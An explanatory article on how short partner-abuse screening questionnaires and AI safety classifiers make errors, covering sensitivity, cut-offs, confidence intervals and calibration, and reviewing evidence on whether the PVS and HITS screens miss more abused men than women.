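# When short screening tests miss more cases in one group: partner-abuse questionnaires, automated safety classifiers and separate cut-offs

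## How a short screen works and how its errors are counted

A brief screen uses one or a few questions to sort people into "follow up" and "do not follow up". Emergency departments and family doctors use brief screens to look for partner abuse, which means physical, sexual or psychological harm by a current or former partner. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use safety classifiers in a similar way. These are models that label or score a message as harmful, or as a sign that someone is at risk. All of these tests make errors, sometimes more in one group than in another. The Partner Violence Screen (PVS), a three-question test, identified about two thirds of the abused women in the study that introduced it. In *Male victims of partner violence*, Mills and colleagues (2006) found that it identified fewer than half of the abused men in a small emergency-department sample.

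A clinic could lower the cut-off for men, so that milder answers count as positive. More abused men would then get a follow-up conversation, but so would more men who have not been abused. If the clinic then reported only that its screen catches equal shares of abused men and abused women, nobody could tell whether the screen was still less accurate for men. Whether a separate cut-off can help the under-served group without hiding lower accuracy depends on what the screen outputs and which errors are counted.

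### Two questionnaires

Feldhaus et al. (1997) developed the Partner Violence Screen (PVS) with women in two urban emergency departments, as reported in *Accuracy of 3 Brief Screening Questions for Detecting Partner Violence*. Staff can complete it in 20 seconds, according to a commentary by Freas (1997), *Quick Screening for Partner Violence in the ED*. The University of Iowa's *Partner Violence Screen (PVS)* (2024) reprints the three questions: whether anyone has hit, kicked, punched or otherwise hurt the patient in the past year, and if so, who; whether the patient feels safe in the current relationship; and whether a former partner is making the patient feel unsafe now.

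Medical Algorithms' *Partner Violence Screen* gives one point for each answer that points to violence, counts an injury only if a current or former partner caused it, and sets the cut-off, the score at or above which a test counts as positive, at 1. Scores run from 0 to 3. People often shorten the rule to "positive at one yes", which is slightly inaccurate because "no" is the worrying answer to the question about feeling safe. A cut-off of 0 would flag everyone, so a clinic that wanted a more lenient PVS for men would have to change the questions.

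Patients taking HITS (Hurt, Insult, Threaten, Scream) rate how often a partner does each of these four things, from "never" (1) to "frequently" (5), so totals run from 4 to 20. Sherin, Sinacore, Li and colleagues (1998), in *HITS*, set a cut-off of 10.5 by comparing 160 women at a family practice, whose mean score was 6.13, with 99 women who identified themselves as victims, whose mean was 15.15. Of the patients, 91% scored below the cut-off, and 96% of the victims scored above it. Those figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because women who already call themselves victims should be easier to detect than patients who have told no one.

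Totals are whole numbers, so a cut-off of 10.5 means that 11 or more is positive, but the form in the State of Oregon's *Hurt, Insult, Threaten, and Scream* counts 10 as positive. A woman whose partner hurts and threatens her "rarely" and insults and screams at her "sometimes" scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10, which is positive in Oregon and negative under the original rule. MDCalc's *Hurt, Insult, Threaten, Scream (HITS) Score*, an online calculator for clinicians, uses "above 10" and repeats a suggestion of "above 11" for men, which raises the cut-off for men instead of lowering it.

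A five-item version adds a question about forced sex and is scored from 5 to 25. The State of Connecticut's *Extended–Hurt, Insulted, Threaten, Scream (E-HITS)* sets the cut-off at 7. The HBCD Study, an American study of child development, lists a cut-off of 8.5 from an earlier paper and 3.5 for its own use. The two are equivalent because the study's scale starts at 0 instead of 5.

### From message to action

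A safety classifier scores a message instead of answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's moderation model accepts text or images and returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, violence and self-harm. The developer decides how to respond, such as by filtering the message, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account. In its developer guide, OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy, not as automatic blocks.

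The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) assigns each possible label a probability for a given Bangla prompt. If "unsafe" gets 0.43 or more, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise, if no label gets more than 0.55, the prediction is too uncertain and the prompt goes to review. Everything else passes, including a prompt with 0.38 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for a harmless label. A second setting, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts, lowers the refusal cut-off to 0.35, so the system would refuse that same prompt.

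Some classifiers give the operator a word instead of a score. Many guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models and placed before or after a chatbot, work this way. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step). *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability that the model gave to that token. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses the same method in a product, with an adjustable cut-off on the probability of "unsafe".

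*OpenGuardrails* also argues that nobody can move the cut-off in guard models that write out a formatted verdict, because their first token carries no judgement. That seems too strong, because an engineer who runs the model can read the probability at the point where the verdict appears. But a customer who receives only the finished text has no cut-off to move. With the models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), that customer can make one coarse adjustment by treating the middle label, "controversial", as either safe or unsafe.

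### Four cells and the rates they yield

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the longer test or expert label that decides who counts as a true case. The older term is "gold standard", which, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* observes, endorses such tests more warmly than they always deserve. Feldhaus et al. used two long questionnaires, the Index of Spouse Abuse and the Conflict Tactics Scale. For the 255 women who completed both the PVS and the Index of Spouse Abuse, the published percentages work out to these counts:

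| | Abused (by the Index) | Not abused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVS positive | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| PVS negative | 22 | 155 | 177 |
| Total | 62 | 193 | 255 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 40 of 62, or 64.5%. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the test does not flag, 22 of 62, or 35.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, 38 of 193, or 19.7%. Clinicians usually report specificity instead, the share of non-cases that the test does not flag, which is 80.3%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, 40 of 78, or 51.3%. Prevalence is the share of true cases in the whole sample, 62 of 255, or 24.3%.

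Of the 177 women who screened negative, 22 (12.4%) were true cases. This figure is easily confused with the PVS's miss rate, which is the share of all true cases that screen negative. The 12.4% is low largely because most women in the sample were not cases. Mills and colleagues report "false negative rates" of 14 to 33%, which must also be percentages of the women who screened negative, because the sensitivities they report imply much higher miss rates.

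The measured error rates also depend on the reference standard. Against the Conflict Tactics Scale, the PVS had a sensitivity of 71.4% and a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, so the same questions looked better on both measures.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* applies a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to two populations of 1,000 people. Where half the people have the condition, the test flags 450 cases and 100 non-cases, so precision is 82%. Where 5% have it, the test flags 45 cases and 190 non-cases, so precision is 19%. A difference in precision between two groups is therefore weak evidence that the test works less well in one of them. High precision alone doesn't show that a test works well either, because a guard model can achieve it by flagging very little, as *TRACE* (2026) points out.

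Textbooks, by contrast, tend to treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them inherently stable for practical purposes, but notes that features of the study and the population can change them. *How to Ease the Pain* states the condition that settings and populations must be similar. Men and women answering questions about partner abuse may not meet that condition, and neither may people writing in English and people writing in Bangla.

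### Moving the cut-off

Lowering a cut-off can add flags but never remove them, so sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes the two rates as tied together for any given test. Suppose three abused patients score 12, 9 and 6 on HITS and three other patients score 8, 5 and 4. A cut-off of 11 catches one of the three cases and a cut-off of 9 catches two, both with no false alarms. A cut-off of 6 catches all three but also flags the patient who scored 8.

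The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) measures separation, which is how well scores rank cases above non-cases regardless of the cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. In the example, the case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and random scores give 0.5, as *Deepfake*, a review of methods for detecting faked media, shows.

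If one group scores lower overall but its cases and non-cases are as far apart as the other group's, a lower cut-off for that group can make both error rates equal across the groups. If its cases and non-cases overlap more, a lower cut-off reduces missed cases only by causing more false alarms in the same group.

Cut-offs can also be moved in the other direction, to reduce false alarms. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) caught 89.5% of the toxic prompts in one test set, but its precision was only 54%. Its developers then used separate data to choose a new cut-off, which raised the F1 score from about 67% to 75%. F1 is an average of precision and sensitivity that falls closer to the lower of the two. Raising precision this way normally lowers sensitivity, and F1 does not show by how much, or whose messages the classifier now misses.

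Developers of safety classifiers often publish a different measure, the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.826 for statements of self-harm intent and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This area depends on prevalence because precision does, so comparing it across groups is risky unless cases are equally common in each.

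### Why small groups need an interval

A sensitivity of 64.5% from 62 cases is an estimate, and a different 62 women would have given a different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true proportion:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ is the number of observations used to calculate it, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For sensitivity, $n$ is the number of true cases, not the number of people screened. The interval for the PVS figure is 52% to 75%. *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and for Caregiver Abuse* (Feltner, Peat and colleagues, 2025), an evidence review for a US government advisory panel, reports a slightly wider interval of 51% to 76% for the same result.

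If a group has only ten true cases and a screen catches four, the screen's sensitivity is 40%, but the confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%. The screen could be very poor or as good as the PVS in women. With 1,000 cases and the same sensitivity, the interval would run from 37% to 43%.

The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for small samples. If a screen catches all ten of ten cases, the interval has zero width, whereas Wilson's interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the textbook interval's coverage also varies erratically with sample size. When the true proportion is one half, the "95%" interval contains it 95.1% of the time at $n=17$ but only 91.9% of the time at $n=40$. For samples of 40 or fewer, the paper recommends Wilson's interval or the similar Jeffreys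 interval. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found the same weakness in simulated tests of language models, where textbook intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time even at $n=100$.

### Two meanings of "calibrate"

In statistics, a score is calibrated if it is a probability that matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 80% of the messages that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 are unsafe. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) measures calibration by sorting scores into 15 equal bands and comparing the predicted probability in each band with the observed frequency. The average gap, weighted by the number of items in each band, is the expected calibration error. A HITS total is not a probability, so nobody can check it this way until someone works out the risk that corresponds to each total.

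Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean resetting a cut-off. OpenAI, for example, warns developers that policies built on its category scores "may need recalibration over time" as the underlying model changes, meaning that developers may need to adjust their own rules. Moving a cut-off changes who gets flagged but leaves every score the same. Making the scores accurate probabilities changes the scores themselves, though the AUC stays the same if their order does. "Calibration" is best kept for this second operation, and the first is better called "moving a cut-off".

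### Three kinds of group

When a questionnaire misses more cases in one group, the group is usually defined by who answers it. For a classifier, the group can be defined by who wrote the message, whom it is about, or what language it is in. OpenAI's developer document touches on all three. Its category for self-harm intent concerns the writer's own state, which men and women, or teenagers and adults, may express in different words even when the danger is the same. Messages seldom reveal the writer's sex or age, so an operator who wanted separate cut-offs would often not know which one to apply.

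The text shows which people it mentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may react to demographic terms themselves. As a partial remedy, it describes training on template sentences that call some subject selfish or foolish. The sentences are hateful when the subject is a real group and harmless when it is an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind to the training data of an earlier version raised its average precision-sensitivity area on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

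Language is visible too, and software can usually identify it. OpenAI reports that its model is more accurate across forty languages than its previous one, but that doesn't show how much accuracy still varies among those languages.

Clinics have already tried a separate cut-off by language. The CEBC, a Californian clearinghouse for child-welfare programmes, summarises a study of 202 women in which the Spanish HITS used a cut-off of 5.5, so that a total of 6, two points above the minimum, was enough. The Spanish version caught every case in the sample and flagged 14% of the non-cases, while the English version caught 86% of cases and flagged 1% of non-cases. The Spanish version also had lower internal consistency (0.61, against 0.76 for the English), which its perfect sensitivity does not reveal.

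## What studies of partner-abuse screens found in men and in women

The claim that brief screens miss more abused men than abused women rests mainly on one study of 53 men. Similar questionnaires have detected most abused women in some studies and few in others. A very large military survey found no difference between the sexes.

### One emergency department in Louisiana

Mills and colleagues recruited men over six weeks in the acute-care area of an urban teaching hospital's emergency department. They excluded those who were under 18, had altered mental status or needed life-saving treatment. Nearly half of the 116 men they approached completed all the questionnaires. Feltner, Peat and colleagues (2025) put the number at 53 in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults*, a summary of their evidence review for the US Preventive Services Task Force. The men's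 average age was 42, and 73% were African-American.

Each man answered the PVS, HITS and the reference standard, the Revised Conflict Tactics Scales (CTS2). The CTS2 asks how often each of 39 behaviours, such as shoving, choking or threatening to hit, occurred in the past year. Mills and colleagues used published population scores for women's aggression towards men to decide who counted as a case. By that rule, 39% of the men counted as cases of psychological abuse and 20% as cases of physical assault.

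The PVS flagged 35% of the psychologically abused men, and HITS flagged 30%. Each flagged about 46% of the physically assaulted men.

These percentages are based on very few men. Sensitivities of 35% and 30% match 7 and 6 of 20 psychologically abused men. For physical assault, 5 of 11 is 45.5%, which Mills and colleagues give as 45% and Feltner and colleagues as 46%. These counts don't quite match the reported prevalences of 39% and 20%, since 20 of 53 is 38% and 11 of 53 is 21%. A few missing answers could explain the difference.

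The Wilson interval for 5 of 11 runs from 21% to 72%. If a screen had caught one more assaulted man, its sensitivity would have been 55%, and it would no longer have missed most of them. The results for psychological abuse are a little firmer, with intervals of 18% to 57% for the PVS and 15% to 52% for HITS, and even the upper ends of those ranges would be poor for a screen.

The false-alarm rates in men were 12 to 17%, close to the 16 to 20% that Feldhaus et al. found for the PVS in women. Among the roughly 42 men who had not been physically assaulted, these rates amount to five to seven false alarms, so 42 to 50% of the flagged men were true cases. This percentage, called precision, was 51% for the PVS in women. A clinic that compared only precision would have seen little difference between the sexes, even though each screen missed 6 of the 11 assaulted men.

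All these figures exclude more than half of the men the researchers approached. The true sensitivity could be lower still if men who hide abuse were also more likely to decline to take part, or higher if the men in the most obvious distress declined.

### The same questionnaires in women

The PVS had a sensitivity of 64.5% in women when measured against the Index of Spouse Abuse. That is 19 percentage points higher than its sensitivity for physical assault in men, but a 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 10 points lower in women to 46 points higher.

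For psychological abuse, the men's result with the PVS is about 30 points below the women's, and the interval of 4 to 50 points excludes zero. However, the two studies counted different mixes of cases. The PVS has no question about insults or humiliation, but the women's study used the Index of Spouse Abuse, which covers physical as well as non-physical abuse, and so included more cases of the kind the PVS covers.

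HITS did much better in a postal survey of women veterans. In *Clinical Utility of an Intimate Partner Violence Screening Tool* (2013), Iverson, King and colleagues sent HITS and the CTS2 to randomly selected women patients of the Veterans Health Administration in New England. HITS came first in half of the packets and second in the rest. Of the 581 women who received a survey, 369 replied, and 160 of these had been in a relationship in the past year and completed both questionnaires. Forty-six of the 160 were cases according to the CTS2. At a cut-off of 6, HITS correctly identified 36 of the 46 (78%), with a false-alarm rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.85.

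A difference in cut-offs may explain much of the gap between the 78% sensitivity in women and the 30% in men. Iverson and colleagues chose 6 because it gave the best balance of errors in these same 160 women. At 7, sensitivity fell to 52%, so it cannot have been higher at the original cut-off of 10.5. Mills and colleagues probably used the original cut-off, given when they did their study. If so, HITS may have done about as badly in the women veterans as in the men.

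The two studies also defined cases differently, although both used the CTS2. Iverson and colleagues counted a woman as a case if she reported even one act of physical assault, sexual coercion or severe psychological aggression. They chose this lenient rule to avoid overlooking abused women. Mills and colleagues used population scores and analysed psychological and physical abuse separately. The settings differed too, with women filling in a form at home and men taking part in an emergency department.

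In another emergency department, part of the PVS did poorly with women too. Nonawzki, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening*, analysed 400 women who took part in May and June 2013. Research assistants read 202 women only the first PVS question, which is about physical violence. The other 198 heard the four statements of the Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool, which cover whether the partner had threatened the woman with a weapon, beaten her so badly that she needed medical care, shown no respect for her feelings or acted as if he or she would like to kill her. Nearly all the women then completed the Index of Spouse Abuse.

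Among women who scored above the Index's cut-offs for both physical and non-physical abuse, the single question identified 8 of 15 (53%) and the four-item tool identified 9 of 12 (75%). When only the physical-abuse cut-off was applied, the single question identified 43%, or 9 of 21. So a question about physical violence missed more than half of the physically abused women, much as the full PVS did among physically assaulted men. The other two PVS questions might have identified some of the women the first one missed.

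Nonawzki and colleagues also cite a result for an even simpler question, "Do you feel safe at home?" In primary care it had a sensitivity of 8.8% and a specificity of 91.2%. Its false-alarm rate was therefore also 8.8%, meaning abused patients were no more likely than others to give a worrying answer.

The evidence review by Feltner and colleagues, which covers 17 studies of 14 partner-abuse screens with 6,119 participants, shows that results vary widely even within one sex. Sensitivity for abuse in the past year ranged from 26% to 87%. The lowest figure comes from pregnant women who answered the short form of the Woman Abuse Screening Tool. Two other screens detected 51% and 66% of cases in pregnant women. In one study of current abuse at the first-trimester visit, the Abuse Assessment Screen detected 12% of cases, with no false positives.

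Mills and colleagues found 30 to 46% in men, which falls inside this range for women. Theirs is the only one of the 17 studies that looked at men alone. The table shows their results beside those for women, with Wilson intervals. The men's counts were reconstructed from the percentages.

| People tested | Screen | Reference standard | Cases flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
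| Men, emergency department | PVS | CTS2, physical assault | 5 of 11 | 45% (21–72%) |
| Men, emergency department | HITS | CTS2, physical assault | 5 of 11 | 45% (21–72%) |
| Men, emergency department | PVS | CTS2, psychological abuse | 7 of 20 | 35% (18–57%) |
| Men, emergency department | HITS | CTS2, psychological abuse | 6 of 20 | 30% (15–52%) |
| Women, two emergency departments | PVS | Index of Spouse Abuse | 40 of 62 | 65% (52–75%) |
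| Women, emergency department | First PVS question only | Index of Spouse Abuse, physical part | 9 of 21 | 43% (24–63%) |
| Women veterans, by post | HITS, cut-off 6 | CTS2, physical, sexual or severe psychological abuse | 36 of 46 | 78% (64–88%) |
| Women veterans, by post | HITS, cut-off 7 | CTS2, physical, sexual or severe psychological abuse | 24 of 46 | 52% (38–66%) |

### Studies with better results in men

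Shakil, Donald, Sinacore and Krepcho (2005) validated HITS with men a year before Mills and colleagues published their results. They compared known victims with clinic patients, as the developers of HITS had done with women. UNC CFAR's *HITS (Hurt-Insult-Threaten-Scream)*, an entry in a University of North Carolina database of research instruments, records that Shakil and colleagues also checked HITS against the Conflict Tactics Scale.

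The two studies of HITS in women suggest how much testing a screen on known victims can overstate the share of cases it catches. HITS caught 96% of self-identified victims but, at the same cut-off, at most 52% of abused women veterans recruited from a general patient list. The studies also differed in their populations and definitions of a case, which may explain part of this drop of at least 44 points. Still, a drop of that size could reduce an excellent result in known male victims to something like the result in Louisiana.

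*High sensitivity and specificity screening for clinically significant intimate partner violence* (Heyman and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study and harder to dismiss. It used surveys of the US armed forces at 82 installations worldwide. The samples were 54,543 active-duty service members in 2006, 48,909 in 2008, and 31,849 spouses across both years. Response rates in 2006 and 2008 were 45% and 49% among service members but only 12% and 11% among spouses.

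Heyman and colleagues looked for the shortest set of questions that could reproduce a diagnosis of partner abuse under two standard manuals, the ICD-11 and the DSM-5. Four questions were enough for physical abuse, with sensitivity above 90% and a false-alarm rate below 5%, and two were enough for psychological abuse. They report that the questions were equally accurate for men and women, and for people who committed abuse and people who suffered it.

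These results are not evidence that the PVS or HITS is accurate, because Heyman and colleagues tested different questions. Their reference standard was also narrower, counting only abuse that met diagnostic criteria. Serious abuse is usually easier to detect than a single shove or threat. The short screens and the diagnoses also came from the same surveys, so if some of the same answers were used for both, the two would agree partly for that reason.

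But built-in agreement would raise sensitivity in both sexes, so it doesn't readily explain why sensitivity was equal in men and women. The study is good evidence that a short questionnaire can work about as well for men as for women, at least among military families who answer a survey. It is less certain how well the same questions would work when a nurse asks them in a busy emergency department.

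### One tool, one setting, both sexes

The best way to compare a screen's sensitivity in men and women is to give both groups the same screen and the same reference standard in the same clinic. Such studies are rare. *Evaluation of the measurement properties of intimate partner violence screening instruments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of 18 instruments for the general population. Twelve of the instruments had been tested only in women and six in both sexes. An instrument could count among the six even if men and women were tested in separate studies, so fewer than six may have been compared directly. Li and colleagues also judged the methods inadequate in most of the tests against a reference standard.

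Kraanen, Vedel and colleagues (2013), in *Screening on Perpetration and Victimization of Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)*, came close to the clean test. They studied 135 men and 62 women at two sites of a Dutch addiction-treatment organisation. Every patient answered a four-question interview, the Jellinek Inventory for assessing Partner Violence, and then the physical-violence questions of the CTS2. Two of the four screening questions ask what a partner did to the patient, and two ask what the patient did to a partner.

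The CTS2 identified 82 patients who had suffered physical violence in the past year. When a yes to any of the four questions counted as positive, the screen detected 35 of 42 victims (83%) at the first site and 32 of 40 (80%) at the second, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 19%. All 33 victims of severe violence screened positive.

Kraanen and colleagues did not report these results separately for men and women, so the study cannot show whether the screen missed more men. But the screen probably caught most of the male victims. If men made up the same share of the victims as of the patients, about 56 of the 82 victims were men. The screen missed 15 victims, so even if all 15 were men, it caught about 41 of the 56, or 73%. That percentage could be lower if far fewer of the victims were men.

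Some of this success came from asking patients about their own violence, which the PVS and HITS do not do. The two questions about what a partner did identified only 56 of the 82 victims (68%). The two about the patient's own violence identified 11 more, probably because about 70% of patients in violent relationships were both victims and perpetrators.

The screen's measured agreement with the CTS2 may also be somewhat inflated. Patients always answered the screen just before the CTS2, and someone who has just said no to a short question may be reluctant to say yes to a longer version of it. However, results at the second site nearly matched those at the first, so chance in choosing the cut-off is unlikely to explain the high sensitivity.

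### How firmly the gap is established

The PVS and HITS did have low sensitivity among the men in Louisiana, and for psychological abuse even the upper ends of the intervals are only a little above one half. Mills and colleagues had good grounds to conclude that neither screen was accurate enough for men in that emergency department. A clinic that gives either screen to men should not treat a negative result as reassurance.

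The evidence that these screens work less well in men than in women is much weaker. Mills and colleagues tested no women, so every comparison uses figures for women from other hospitals, other years, other definitions of abuse and, for HITS, probably another cut-off. With the same or similar questions, results in women range from clearly better than in men to no better. A sex difference of 20 points or more and no difference at all are both quite possible.

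Little evidence supports the broader claim that brief screens in general are less sensitive for men. The one large study that compared the sexes found equivalent accuracy, and the Dutch screen identified most victims in a sample that was two-thirds men. The questions, the setting and the severity of the abuse may all matter more than the patient's sex. Men may still hide abuse more often or describe it in milder terms, but the existing accuracy studies cannot separate these effects from those of differences between the studies.

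Eleven physically assaulted men are too few to estimate how many more men a lower HITS cut-off would catch, so clinics cannot use these data to set a separate cut-off for men. The evidence is strong enough to justify a proper study of both sexes.

### The Task Force's position on screening men

The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) recommends partner-abuse screening for women of reproductive age, including those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. The recommendation has a grade of B, based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. The Task Force gave no grade for men. It judged the evidence on how screens perform in men to be inadequate, and it found no eligible studies of screening, treatment or harms in men.

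Men and women experience partner abuse at similar rates, according to national survey figures that Feltner and colleagues cite. In the past year, 7% of women and 7% of men experienced some form of it, and over a lifetime 47% of women and 44% of men did. The consequences differ more, with 87% of abused women and 60% of abused men reporting adverse effects on their health or social lives.

The USPSTF illustrates the yield of screening women with HARK (Humiliation, Afraid, Rape, Kick), a four-question screen with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 women of whom 15% are abused, HARK would find 12,000 of the 15,000 cases and produce 4,250 false positives. The USPSTF statement lists 81,000 true positives, which is impossible with 15,000 cases and looks like the number of true negatives. A screen with 46% sensitivity, the figure for physical assault among men in Louisiana, would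 find 6,900 cases and miss 8,100 in a population of the same size and prevalence.

Finding more cases may not leave anyone better off. Three trials with 3,759 women compared screening with no screening, and none found less abuse or better health in the screened group over 3 to 18 months. The Task Force based its recommendation instead on trials of programmes that combine several kinds of support over many visits. Some of these programmes helped pregnant women and new mothers, and the Task Force extended the conclusion to other women of reproductive age but not to men. It lists shame, self-blame, retaliation by a partner and the stigma of a false alarm among the possible harms of screening men.

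Feltner and colleagues call for accuracy studies in men, in same-sex couples and in transgender people. Without waiting for such studies, the American Academy of Neurology recommends routine screening of all its members' patients, and the Veterans Health Administration already screens men. *Sex Differences in Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Screening Administration and Outcomes* reports that Veterans Health Administration staff wrongly classified men as negative more often than they did women.

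## Why a screen misses more cases in one group

An abused man gets a follow-up conversation only if the questions cover what happened to him, he answers them openly, and the clinician records the result correctly. A screen's measured sensitivity also depends on which acts researchers count as abuse and how many cases are mild. A lower cut-off can address only some of these five causes.

### Questions written with women in mind

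The PVS asks whether anyone has hurt the patient and whether the patient feels safe. A man whose partner monitors his phone and keeps him away from his family may truthfully answer that nobody has hurt him and that he feels safe, and so score 0, the same as a man with no problems at home.

Questions about safety may work particularly badly for men. Yakubovich, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Intimate partner violence victimisation in early adulthood*, surveyed 2,128 women and 1,145 men from a British birth cohort at the age of 21. Among those who had experienced abuse, 56% of the women but only 14% of the men had felt scared of a partner. The men may have had less to fear or been less willing to admit fear. In either case, a screen that relies on questions about fear will flag a smaller share of abused men than of abused women.

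Two small studies found no sign of a simpler explanation, that men misunderstand the questions or find them irrelevant. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Velonis, Maddox and colleagues read twenty men in a large city nine screening questions developed for women. Some of the men were at average risk of abuse and some at elevated risk. When asked, all twenty correctly explained what each question meant and thought it appropriate to ask.

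*Cognitive Testing of the CASR-SF for Men* describes a similar exercise with 18 men in New Brunswick, Canada, who had experienced partner abuse. The men discussed the 15 questions in the short form of the Composite Abuse Scale and found no irrelevant questions and no important gaps. They recognised fear as part of their experience but defined it in different ways, so a single question about fear may not mean the same thing to all of them.

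Neither study tested the PVS or HITS, and a 15-question scale can cover much that a three-question screen leaves out. A man can also understand a question and still not answer it truthfully. Even for women, the coverage of most screens has been poorly checked. None of the 23 studies Li and colleagues reviewed had at least 30 experts judge an instrument's content, the minimum recommended in their checklist.

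### Testing whether a question works alike in men and women

A scale has measurement invariance if equal levels of the thing it measures yield equal scores in every group. When a single question breaks this rule, psychologists call it differential item functioning. The standard example is a question about crying spells in a depression questionnaire. Women are more likely to say yes than equally depressed men, so a questionnaire that counts crying underestimates depression in men.

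Yakubovich, Heron and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Burden of Intimate Partner Violence by Sex and Sexual Identity*, looked for such differences in a random sample of 2,412 Toronto residents. Interviewers first asked the four HITS questions and a fifth about restricted freedom, covering the past ten years. The 37% who said yes to any of them then answered 20 more detailed questions about abuse. The researchers modelled the chance that a person says yes to a question as

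$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's overall level of abuse, estimated from all the answers. The difficulty $b$ is the level at which half of people say yes, and $a$ measures how steeply the chance rises around that level. Differential item functioning appears as a different $b$, or a different $a$, for men and women.

Six questions had a different $b$ for women and men. For "my partner screams and yells at me", $a$ was 5.41, and $b$ was 0.96 for women and 0.76 for men. At a level of 0.96, a woman has a 50% chance of saying yes and a man has a 75% chance. At the same level, men were also more likely to say yes to questions about jealousy, thrown objects, and partners who did not want them to have friends or see their family. Women were more likely to say yes only to the question about partners who made them afraid for their lives. At the level where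 a woman has a 50% chance of saying yes to it, a man has a 17% chance.

These results might help explain why the PVS did badly in men, since two of its three questions are about safety. They do not explain why HITS did badly, because HITS includes a question about screaming, which men in Toronto endorsed more readily than equally abused women did.

The Toronto method has two limitations, however. Anyone who said no to all the HITS questions never answered the longer scale, so the analysis leaves out the men whom HITS misses completely. The model also detects only questions that differ from the rest. If men under-reported every kind of abuse to the same degree, its estimate of the abuse they had suffered would be too low.

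Other studies have also found that questions work differently in men and women. O'Hara, Perkins and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement Invariance Across Sexes in Intimate Partner Abuse Research*, studied 1,654 divorcing people whom courts had sent to mediation. The same five kinds of abuse emerged in both sexes, but the individual questions did not contribute to them in the same way. Questions about sexual abuse and about threats and escalating violence seemed the most likely source of the difference. *An Exploration of Measurement Invariance Across Sex in Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* found several questions that worked differently by sex in part of the CTS2 among 901 young adults, but these questions covered violence people had committed, not violence they had suffered. In early results from 507 Canadians, Ford-Gilboe, Wathen and colleagues (2020), in *NNVAWI Abstracts*, found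 gender differences in individual answers and in people's reasons for fearing a partner.

None of these studies tested the PVS or HITS as a clinic would use them. This gap is unlikely to close soon, because invariance was among the properties that the studies in Li and colleagues' review reported least often.

### What patients keep to themselves

Some men answer no to a screening question even though they know the true answer is yes. Portnoy and colleagues' *Sex Differences in Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Screening Administration and Outcomes* cites earlier research in which abused men described shame, ridicule and a fear that nobody would take them seriously. Other men do not think of what happened as abuse.

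The wording of a question can make this better or worse. *Interpartner Agreement on Intimate Partner Violence Reports* explains that the CTS2 lists behaviours because people recognise that a specific act took place more readily than they call it violent. Questions that present abuse as a crime seem to produce fewer reports. Hines and Douglas compare two kinds of American survey in *Male Victims of Female-Perpetrated Intimate Partner Violence*. In a 1985 family survey that asked about acts, 11.6% of men and 12.4% of women had used violence against a partner in the past year. In a crime survey covering 2003 to 2012, only 1.4 men and 6.2 women per 1,000 reported an assault by a partner.

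Both sexes reported far less in the crime survey, but the drop was much larger for male victims. Hines and Douglas say the totals are low because most people do not consider violence by a family member a crime. Critics of act-counting surveys prefer the crime figures because they think a list of acts is too narrow to capture partner abuse. The comparison alone does not show whether men were hiding serious assaults or leaving out trivial ones.

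Patients may disclose even less abuse to a clinician than they do in a survey. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) screened 1.33 million patients in the year to September 2023, and about 5% said yes to at least one question. In national surveys that Portnoy and colleagues cite, about 28% of male veterans and about 28% of female veterans reported abuse in the past year. The surveys may have covered more kinds of behaviour, but a difference this large suggests that many abused patients don't disclose the abuse when a clinician asks.

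These figures do not establish that men stay silent more often. Women made up 23% of the patients who said yes but only about 9% of all VHA patients. That could be because men were more reluctant to say yes, or because staff screened a larger share of the women, since VHA policy requires yearly screening of women of reproductive age.

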